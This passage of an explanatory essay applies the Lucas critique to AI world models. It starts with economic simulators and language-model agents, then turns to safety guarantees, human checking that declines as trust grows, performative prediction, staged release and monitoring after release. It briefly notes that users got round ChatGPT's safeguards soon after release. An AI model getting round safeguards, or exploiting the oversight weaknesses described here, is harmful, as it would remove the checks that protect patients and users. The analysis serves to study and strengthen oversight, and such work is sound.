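| Business-cycle model (11) | Government spending rises from 20% to 25% of output and fluctuates more persistently | 2.91 / 0.30 | 0.69 / 0.02 |
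| Job search (12) | More generous unemployment benefit | 4.23 / 0.15 | 5.68 / 0.02 |
| New Keynesian with climate (17) | Carbon tax that cuts emissions per unit of output by 40% | 6.91 / 0.31 | 6.69 / 0.11 |
| Firm entry (11) | Cost of starting a firm falls by 30% | 15.11 / 0.30 | 18.88 / 0.03 |
| New Keynesian (15) | Interest rate responds twice as strongly to inflation | 0.19 / 0.14 | 0.21 / 0.06 |
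| Two kinds of household (22) | Taxes respond more strongly to debt and spending | 0.28 / 0.18 | 0.25 / 0.03 |
| Two countries (45) | Interest rates also respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| European Central Bank model (230) | Euro-area interest rate responds twice as strongly to inflation | 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.17 / 0.03 |

In the first four economies, the new policy moves the averages of the variables. Cheaper entry, for example, raises the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4 in the model's units, far beyond anything in the training data. In the other four, the averages barely change and the errors are small. Hendry and Santos had found the same contrast in their tests for breaks, which easily detected shifts in averages but not changes in responses. The very large errors therefore come mostly from states unlike those in the training data. The doubled response to inflation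 is much closer to the change of rule that Taylor estimated for the Federal Reserve, and the transformer seems to handle it quite well.

But the small errors may be misleading, because Xu measures them against the fluctuations of the old regime. Suppose we score the old subsidy equation this way after ρ falls from 0.9 to 0.2. Subsidies now fade quickly, so subsidies and orders both vary much less than before. The equation's typical error is only 0.35 on the old scale, but it is 3.5 times as large as the actual variation in orders. An analyst who always predicted normal orders would have an error of 0.10 on the same scale. An error of 0.2 in the New Keynesian economy could reflect a similar failure.

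### Training on policies that never happened

To train on several rules, Xu kept the total at 5,000 quarters, but took 3,000 from the original policy with shocks of one to five times the normal size and 2,000 from four other policies. According to the abstract, this cut the error under a changed rule by a factor of 10 to 280 when the new rule shifted the range of states.

The linear regression had the largest improvements. The transformer's error fell by a factor of 10 to 51 in the first four economies. It did not fall in the two-country model, and it rose in the European Central Bank's model, where Xu thinks the network was too small for the wider range of data. Training on several rules made the larger networks less accurate on familiar states. It roughly halved their errors under extreme shocks in most economies, but raised them in the climate and firm-entry models, in one case from 3.2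 to 10.6.

One of the four added policies was the policy used in the test, so the networks trained on 500 quarters, or 125 years, of the economy under the new rule. Xu says this and does not claim that the networks can generalise to an unseen rule. The experiment shows that a structural model can supply data that history does not contain, and that a network can learn from them. Xu has not yet tested the networks on a policy left out of training, or compared the DSGE data with equally varied data from a model without economic theory.

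Xu also explains why a network cannot work out the new regime from the old data. Under a new policy, a network can still use the relations it has learned that hold under any rule. For example, if machines lose 15% of their value each year, next year's stock is always 85% of this year's plus new orders. But orders depend on the subsidies that firms expect, and therefore on the whole future rule. Someone has to solve the structural model again to find out how such forward-looking decisions change. Training a network on the results does not remove the need for this step, which is the fourth in the procedure that Lucas's followers developed.

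The DSGE models also supply the correct answers in this benchmark, so a good score shows that a network has learned to imitate a DSGE model, not that the model describes a real economy. Xu assumes that deep parameters such as price stickiness stay fixed when the rule changes, but Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez found that price stickiness had drifted in American data. A network trained on these simulations would learn the same mistake, and Xu warns that such data can be "confidently wrong" if the model is wrong.

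The preprint has some inconsistencies. Xu counts four, eight or ten environments in different places, though only eight have results, and gives the largest improvement as 280-fold in the abstract but 670-fold later. The 670-fold figure is for the linear regression in the firm-entry model.

### Two economic world models

Two other papers from 2026 apply the idea of a world model to economics. One uses a neural network to solve a structural model that economists have already written down, while the other trains networks to learn from survey data how households behave.

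*Equilibrium World Models* (Schaab and Scheidegger, 2026) begins with the difficulty of solving large DSGE models. A common method uses a neural network to propose everyone's decisions, simulates the economy and measures how far those decisions violate the model's equations. For example, the household's Euler equation requires an expected value to equal 1. If the proposed decisions make it 1.05, the error is 0.05, and training reduces it. But the method checks the equations only in states that the simulated economy visits. In a model of Fort Knox, if guards were on duty in every simulated state, the method would not check the thieves' decisions when the vault is unguarded.

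Schaab and Scheidegger also check the equations in rare, stressed and hypothetical states, which they generate from the model itself. In a simple growth model with rare disasters, this cut the errors after a disaster by a factor of about ten. In a model of several countries, their method succeeded from nearly all random starting points, and the usual method from none. They also solved a model in which households differ in wealth, using a network that summarises the distribution in a few numbers, at least 25 times fewer than before. These households act on a summary, like those in Chang and colleagues' simulation, but Schaab and Scheidegger check the households' decisions against the full distribution.

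This approach is consistent with Lucas's argument, because an economist studying a new policy rule puts it into the equations and solves for behaviour again. The network does not learn from data how the economy moves, so the results depend entirely on the assumed preferences and technology. The economist checks the accuracy of the results only in selected states.

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) trains networks to imitate American households, using survey records of spending and working hours from 2014 to 2018. It then places these simulated households in a conventional model of firms, banks and government. In the test years, 2020–24, the predicted distribution of household spending overlapped with the actual one by 94.9%. The model's one-year forecasts of output, consumption and capital for 2024 were within 0.8% of the recorded figures, but it did not predict the 2020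 downturn.

How households change their behaviour matters more for predicting a policy's effects than how much they usually spend. The networks were much worse at predicting these changes than at predicting usual spending. Their errors imply that they explained about 22% of the variation in how individual households changed their spending, and 11% of the variation in how they changed their working hours.

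Mi and colleagues then simulated a policy in which government debt rises to 180% of GDP by 2018, instead of 105%, and falls back to 121% by 2024. Taxes fall at first and must rise later. Households that understood this would save some of the tax cut. The simulated households respond to changes in their circumstances, but they keep the habits that the networks learned from 2014–18, when no such policy was in force. Their consumption rose by 0.68% in the short run, compared with 0.24% in a standard model by Mark Gertler whose households plan ahead. We would expect a larger rise if the simulated households ignored the later taxes, but the two models differ in many other ways. Mi and colleagues point out that nobody can observe the correct answer.

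They also let a language model use the simulator to choose taxes. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.9% higher than when the same language model chose without the simulator, mainly because it cut income tax and the simulated households worked 13% more hours. But they used the same simulator to guide the choice and to evaluate the result. Searching for the policy with the best predicted outcome tends to turn up policies whose benefits the simulator overestimates, and these are likely to be unlike any in the data.

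### Which simulated people adapt

Older simulations often give people fixed rules, as does Wossnig's *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models how different taxes would work if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of capital. When the government introduces a wealth tax, simulated households hide some wealth and move some abroad, following preset formulas based on studies of past wealth taxes. With a 2% tax, they declare about 1.5% less and aim to keep 4% of their shares offshore. The percentages vary with the tax rate, but the formulas stay the same if, for example, the government also taxes people who leave. The fixed formulas may not matter much for Wossnig's conclusions about inequality, which depended more on how unequal investment returns are.

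Agents trained by reinforcement learning can adapt more fully. They try many actions and come to favour those that bring more reward, such as income minus the effort of working. Mi and colleagues cite several simulations in which households and a government learn together, including the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues first released in 2020. If the government raises taxes and the households continue training, they will look for a way of working and saving that suits the new rates. If the researcher stops their training first, they follow a fixed rule, as Wossnig's households do. Even if they keep learning, the researcher has to specify the reward, which plays the same role as preferences in a DSGE model and can be wrong in the same way. The agents may also need many simulated lifetimes to adjust, so the simulation is little guide to how quickly real people would.

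Language-model agents adapt without further training. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model stays fixed during a simulation, but the agents reason in words about the economy, remember what has happened to them and revise their plans. An agent can therefore respond to a tax as soon as it reads the announcement, as Lucas's households do.

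In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) use agents of this kind to search for good income-tax rates. The agents play characters with different backgrounds, and how strongly they respond to taxes depends on the rates, so the best rate keeps moving and has to be recalculated. This is an advantage over a model with a fixed response. Karten and colleagues also claim that letting the agents vote on who sets taxes "mitigates the Lucas critique", because the rules can then evolve with the economy. But voting only changes which rules the agents live under, and doesn't make their response to a given rule more like that of real people.

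In *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) make a language model the policymaker in six DSGE simulators. It chooses an action each turn, and the simulator calculates the effect. The people in the simulated economy can adapt only as far as the DSGE model allows. If the researcher solved that model for an ordinary policy rule, these people will expect the rule to continue, however often the language model departs from it.

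### Comparing simulated people with real ones

A simulated agent that responds to a policy change may still respond in the wrong way, so researchers need to check its behaviour against evidence from people, which they often don't do. *GPS-Bench* (2026) cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg of 35 studies that used such simulations. In 15 of the studies, the only check was whether the results seemed plausible.

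A model that matches a group's overall behaviour may still fail to predict how the group will respond to a policy change. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compares language models with human players in games where people in a network decide whether to cooperate, and finds that agents can reproduce the group's outcome without behaving like the individuals in it. Suppose that 60% of choices are cooperative. Everyone might cooperate 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always cooperate while the rest never do. A small reward for cooperating might easily sway people in the first case but have almost no effect in the second.

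The size of an effect is also harder to reproduce than its direction. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that language models reproduced several patterns in how people revise their beliefs, but concluded that researchers still need human data to estimate effect sizes.

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four language models directly on the effects of policies, using questions about 40 published findings, with five styles of prompt and ten repetitions. The models answered 79.6% of the questions correctly. They scored 98.7% on the 14 yes-or-no questions, but the right answer was "no" for at least 13 of them, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored at least 93%. On the other 26, the models had to say whether something rose, fell or did not change significantly, and they were right 69.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 did by far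 the best, scoring 94.3% on these 26 questions and 96.3% overall.

On the questions about direction, the models did about as well on surprising findings (69%) as on obvious ones (68%), but the two findings they most often got wrong were both surprising. Only 38% of answers were right about laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns, which increased violent crime according to the study He used, and 39% were right about an experiment in which more parents collected their children late after daycare centres began fining them for it. When the prompt mentioned an invented consensus among analysts that the policy had no effect, accuracy on the questions about direction fell to 34.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

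He chose findings prominent enough to be in the models' training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. His evidence against this, that the models did no better on frequently cited studies, is weak because all the studies are prominent. The questions also test only the direction of each effect. The old subsidy equation would pass such a test after ρ falls to 0.2, because it correctly predicts that a subsidy of 10 increases orders, even though it predicts 9 extra machines instead of 2.

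A common safeguard is to compare a language model's answers with people's in some cases and, if they agree, use the model in related cases that lack human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls this "validate-then-simulate". When the new case involves a new policy, this method assumes, as the forecasting models of the 1960s did, that a relation which held under the old policy will hold under the new one.

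A stronger test would compare simulated people with real ones after a kind of policy that was missing from the training data. For simulations of how a population responds to government measures, *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) recommends fitting the model to earlier years and testing it on later ones. For policies that nobody tried, it suggests checking that the simulated response is reasonable, for instance that a stricter policy leads to more compliance. This check would rule out absurd models, but most wrong models would still pass it.

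Mi and colleagues' test years come closer to testing a change in policy, because the United States responded to the pandemic with large payments to households, unlike anything in 2014–18. Their networks predicted changes in individual spending about as well in 2020–24 as before. But among households whose income had fallen, they predicted a median cut in spending of about 7.5%, and the actual cut was about 3%. Friedman's theory would explain this if families saw their losses as temporary or expected the government to help. The test does not distinguish these explanations from others, such as savings built up during lockdowns.

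## World models that must predict the response to an AI system

Some AI researchers want to use world models to help prove that an AI system is safe before anyone uses it. This is more demanding than simulating a tax change, where a poor model may lead a government to choose the wrong rate. The world model must predict how people will behave around a system they have not yet encountered.

### Proofs that depend on a world model

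Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing alone cannot establish that a powerful AI system is safe, because testers may miss serious faults. Users of ChatGPT, for example, got round its safeguards within a day of its release, after months of evaluation. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to provide a guarantee with a number attached, using three components:

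- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects, such as a maximum yearly risk of injury;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

Nobody has to understand how the AI system works internally, and outsiders can inspect the assumptions. But the guarantee holds in the real world only if the world model is right about everything that matters for safety, including people's reactions to the system.

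Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of such a reaction, though they use it to show the limits of testing. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without human intervention, but that record will no longer be a good guide to safety if other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. A world model would have the same fault if its simulated drivers always behaved as real drivers did during the test.

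In Lucas's notation, releasing the system changes λ, and the behaviour of users, other drivers and competitors is θ(λ). A world model trained on data from before the release describes behaviour at the old λ. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions do not by themselves show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can enter at many stages, and some persist after developers update the model with new data.

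### A correct proof and seven times the harm

For example, an AI system might draft prescriptions, 1% of which contain a dangerous error. Doctors check 90% of the drafts and catch every error in the ones they check. Patients therefore receive a dangerous prescription in 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1% of cases, and the verifier correctly proves this from the world model.

After a few months of mostly good drafts, the doctors trust the system more and check only 30% of them. The rate of harm rises to 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.7%. The system makes no more errors than before, and the proof contains no mistake. The world model treated the 90% checking rate as fixed, but it depended on how much the doctors trusted the system.

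Making the system more accurate may not help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models checking as a decision in which people spend less time looking for errors when they expect fewer. In a simple version, a doctor who checks a draft for t minutes misses an error with probability e^(−t), and an error that reaches a patient is as costly as 1,000 minutes of work. If a share q of drafts contain errors, she chooses t to minimise

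t + 1,000 × q × e^(−t)

At the best choice of t, the share of drafts whose errors reach patients, q × e^(−t), is 0.1% for any q above 0.1%. When 1% of drafts contain errors, she checks each one for 2.3 minutes and catches 90% of them. If the developer reduces errors to 0.2%, she checks for 0.7 minutes and catches half, so she saves time but her patients are no safer. She stops checking only when errors fall below 0.1%, and patients then benefit from any further reduction.

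The doctor in this calculation knows the true error rate. If she thinks one draft in 700 contains an error when one in 100 actually does, she checks for about 20 seconds, catches 30% of errors and misses an error in 0.7% of drafts.

*Counting the Bandages* suggests making errors easier to find. In the simple version, if the doctor could find them twice as fast, the share reaching patients would halve to 0.05%. These are theoretical results, and under other assumptions a more accurate system lets slightly more errors through.

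### How checking changes with experience

Experiments support the idea that trust reduces checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the system's errors if they viewed AI more favourably or if a correction took extra effort. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites 2008 work by Bahner and colleagues, which found that people check an automated aid more after they have seen it make a mistake.

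People can also check and still miss the error. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which inexperienced mammogram readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. A world model that assumes every check is effective would overestimate how many errors people catch, even if the checking rate stayed at 90%.

These effects may be smaller among experts doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. All four used experts on realistic tasks, while many of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to take care. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports that nobody has directly tested whether trust reduces checking in everyday conversations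 with chatbots, where users can easily ask again or look something up.

Surveys show how many people skip checking AI output, but not whether they skip it because they trust the AI. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried a tool for reviewing research said they would accept its summaries unchecked.

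Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who have used it about 750 times do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong.

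The comparison may exaggerate how much individuals change, because people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it before they became experienced. It also does not measure how many errors each kind of supervision catches. But it suggests that a developer cannot correct a world model just by lowering the checking rate, because people may change how they supervise.

### Performative prediction

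Machine-learning researchers have a general theory of models that change the data they are meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, start from the fact that a bank which expects a borrower to default will charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write the data that result from using a model as a function of that model. If m stands for the model's parameters, the data follow a distribution D(m), and the bank should judge model m by its errors on D(m), not on data collected before it used the model. (Their own symbol for the parameters is θ, but m corresponds to Lucas's λ.)

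A model whose use changes the data it predicts can be good in two senses. A *stable* model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An *optimal* model has the smallest errors of any model when each is tested on the data that its own use would produce.

We can adapt their example of a biased coin to a bank. Half its applicants look risky and half look safe. If the bank charged everyone the same interest rate, 60% of the risky-looking applicants and 40% of the safe-looking ones would default. But the bank charges more interest when it predicts a higher default rate. For each percentage point its prediction is above or below 50%, the interest it charges moves the true default rate 0.2 points in the same direction.

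| Model | Predicted default, risky group | Actual default, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before use | 60% | 62% | 0.2360 |
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The first model is wrong as soon as the bank uses it. If the bank retrains on the new data, the model predicts 62%, then 62.4%, and soon settles at 62.5%. The optimal model, which is optimal only by the measure of error the modeller has chosen, exaggerates the risk but has a smaller average error. A bank using it charges risky applicants more and safe ones less, which pushes the two groups' default rates further apart and makes defaults easier to predict. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore cause more defaults in the risky group.

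The stable model is closely related to Muth's rational expectations. His farmers' forecast of 80 was stable. Farmers who expected last year's price to continue were in effect retraining on the latest data.

Retraining does not always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

where ε limits how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. The number γ measures how sharply the error curve bends around its lowest point, and β limits how quickly the slope of that curve changes with the model or the data. In the bank example γ and β are equal and ε is 0.2, so each round of retraining removes four-fifths of the remaining gap. When people react too strongly, retraining can go on for ever. If a forecast of a clear bridge sends every driver there, it causes a jam. The retrained model predicts a jam, everyone stays away and the bridge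 is clear.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the convergence result to a wide class of methods that learn continuously. But a stable model can still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining leads to the model with the largest errors of all, and calls stability in such cases a "vacuous guarantee". In the prescription example, updating the checking rate to 30% would make the developer's world model correctly predict 0.7% harm, but would not protect any patients.

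The theory also does not explain why people respond. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that it assumes only that similar models produce similar data, whereas other approaches describe what people want. A developer can therefore retrain without knowing any deep parameters, but only learns what data a model produces by using it. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data. The doctors break this assumption because they check 90% of drafts in the first month and 30% later, although the system has not changed.

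### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

AI systems can also change the behaviour of people who do not use them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies such a change on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Before language models, a proposal tailored to the job took effort, so it helped employers identify able and serious applicants.

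Galdin and Silbert compared about 61,000 coding jobs posted before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They had a language model score proposals on nine questions, such as whether the writer understood the task, and lowered the scores of proposals that workers had copied from their earlier applications. On a small sample, the model agreed with human readers about as well as the readers agreed with each other.

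Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better on this measure improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Better tailoring also predicted that the worker would complete the job. After ChatGPT, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, those that matched the job better had taken less effort. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

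An AI hiring tool trained on records from 2021 would have learned to rank tailored proposals higher, and would have kept doing so after they stopped being informative. Employers had favoured tailored proposals because they wanted able workers and a good proposal took effort to write, but language models then removed almost all of that effort.

Comparing the two periods cannot show that language models caused the whole change, because other things changed too. For instance, the share of applications from workers who had never been hired on the site rose from 13% to 21%. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert used the approach of Lucas's followers. They estimated workers' abilities and costs from the earlier data, removed the proposals from the model and solved it again. In the new solution, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers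 from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%.

These effects were simulated for a market where nothing replaces the proposals, but employers may find substitutes. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on excellent letters written by people. In an interview for Empiricrafting's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, the economist Bo Cowgill argues that AI can blur the differences between applicants or make them clearer, depending on the circumstances.

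Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same website in *Signaling in the Age of AI*. They agree that tailored letters became less informative, but they found no evidence that overall hiring or wages changed. Employers could still have hired different people, as in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, but the result counts against the simulated fall in wages.

### Guarantees that cover many responses

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both very accurate and easy to inspect. They suggest that the world model should instead contain a set of possible behaviours, and that the verifier should check the system against all of them. If doctors might check anywhere from none to all of the drafts, the verifier can prove only that harm stays below 1%. This guarantee holds however much doctors trust the system, but its limit is ten times the original 0.1%.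 To guarantee 0.1%, the developer would have to reduce the system's own error rate to that level.

For some systems, the developer has to rule out some of the ways people might behave, because a car that had to remain safe whatever other drivers did could never drive at all. The proven limit may be too low if the developer rules out something people actually do. For example, if the developer wrongly assumes that doctors will always check at least half the drafts, the verifier will prove a limit of 0.5%, but the true rate may be 0.7%.

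Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model, in response to the possible objection that the world is too complex to model well enough for a proof. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at 0.1%, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula is valid, but ε may be larger than a developer estimated before release once people have adapted to the system.

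They also point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these assumptions explicit. This is an advantage, because a regulator could see the 90% in the prescription model and question it. But the regulator would still need evidence for a different figure.

A new AI system has no past regimes to provide evidence of how people will respond to it. Lucas saw the same difficulty with the American investment tax credit of 1962. DSGE-Gym could simulate the missing regimes because structural models already existed, but nobody has a comparable model of how doctors come to trust software.

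Some researchers use language models to stand in for people. *On the limits of agency in agent-based models* (2024) cites Lucas as a reason for simulating how a population might respond to an epidemic. When the prompt mentioned that people were growing tired of restrictions, fewer of the simulated people isolated themselves and the disease spread further. The simulation helps to explore the effects of fatigue, but the researchers had to specify the fatigue in the prompt.

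The problem also arises when an AI system deals with other AI systems. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that two AI agents that behave identically in every observed situation can choose differently after a change, because their internal models of the world differ. The agents resemble the two kinds of firm in the subsidy example.

### Staged release and limits on scale

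Developers can collect the missing evidence by releasing a system to a few people first and measuring what they do. This delays the full release, and the results may not apply to it. For example, if doctors check 90% of a system's outputs at first and that rate falls by five percentage points a month, it will be 30% after a year, but only down to 85% at the end of a one-month trial. Early users may also check more than later users of a better version, because they have seen the system's faults.

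The results of a small trial can even be wrong for a large release. Cui and colleagues found that workers with access to the AI writing tool got more replies from employers than those without it. A trial with this result would suggest that the tool helps applicants, but they cannot all gain an advantage over each other, and employers learn to pay less attention to letters as more people use such tools. A small release, like Leeper and Zha's modest policy interventions, shows what happens while other people's behaviour stays much the same.

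When developers improve a system between stages, they also change what people are responding to. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a retraining method that limits how much each version differs from the last. This helps the model and people's behaviour stabilise, but known faults may take longer to correct.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest making a guarantee expire after a fixed period unless the verifier can renew it. If checking fell by five points a month, it would still be at 75% after three months, so a three-month guarantee of 0.25% would hold. The developer would need to know how fast behaviour can change. New York's lenders, for example, adjusted to the Federal Reserve within a few months.

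Another option is to limit how much the system may do, which helps even if trust never changes. A team that can check 900 drafts a day will check 90% of 1,000 drafts but only 30% of 3,000, and the number of dangerous prescriptions will rise from 1 a day to 21. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that this is a general problem, because AI output grows with computing power while human oversight does not, so people can check a shrinking share of the output. Using AI to check AI adds capacity, but a checker with the same weaknesses as the system will miss the same errors.

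*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues for limiting volume on similar grounds. If a system's output triples while its error rate halves, the number of harmful outputs that people approve rises by 50%, even if reviewers are as careful as before. But a limit also deprives people of the benefits of the work the system would have done, and limiting one developer may not prevent a change that many systems cause together. On Freelancer.com, for example, only 14% of the later applications used the website's own AI tool, and workers could write their proposals with ChatGPT instead.

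### Monitoring after release

Dalrymple and colleagues also want developers to monitor a system while it is in use and disable it if the world model's predictions fail. The most obvious measure of failure, the rate of errors doctors report, can mislead. Doctors who check 90% of drafts will report errors in 0.9% of all drafts. When they check 30%, reports fall to 0.3%. Harm would have risen sevenfold, but a developer who relied on these reports would conclude that the system had become three times as accurate.

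An independent audit of 1,000 prescriptions would find about one dangerous error in the first case and seven in the second. The hospital could learn more quickly by planting 100 known errors, seeing whether doctors catch 90 or 30, and removing the rest before they reach patients. Given what Bahner and colleagues found, planted errors might also keep doctors alert. But planted errors take up doctors' time, and doctors might check less again if the hospital stopped planting them.

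When behaviour changes, the developer also needs to know why. Retraining may be enough if outside events caused the change, but if the system caused it, the retrained version may change behaviour again. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) develops a way to detect the changes that a model causes in a stream of data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes world models that would detect and correct their own errors during use, but this is still a research programme.

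Switching off a faulty system can itself be dangerous, for example when it is driving a car. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a trustworthy backup. If the backup is a person, their skill may depend on how reliable the AI system is. In a model that *The Institutional Window* uses, people learn from the system's failures and otherwise forget. The share of cases that they must work through themselves to stay competent is

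γ / (φπ + γ)

where π is the system's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from failures and γ is how fast they forget. (This γ has nothing to do with the one in the condition for retraining.) If γ is one hundredth of φ, the share is 50% when the system fails in 1% of cases and 91% when it fails in 0.1%. The figures would be lower if people also learned from checking correct work. But a hospital whose doctors had to write even half of the prescriptions themselves would lose much of the time that it bought the system to save.
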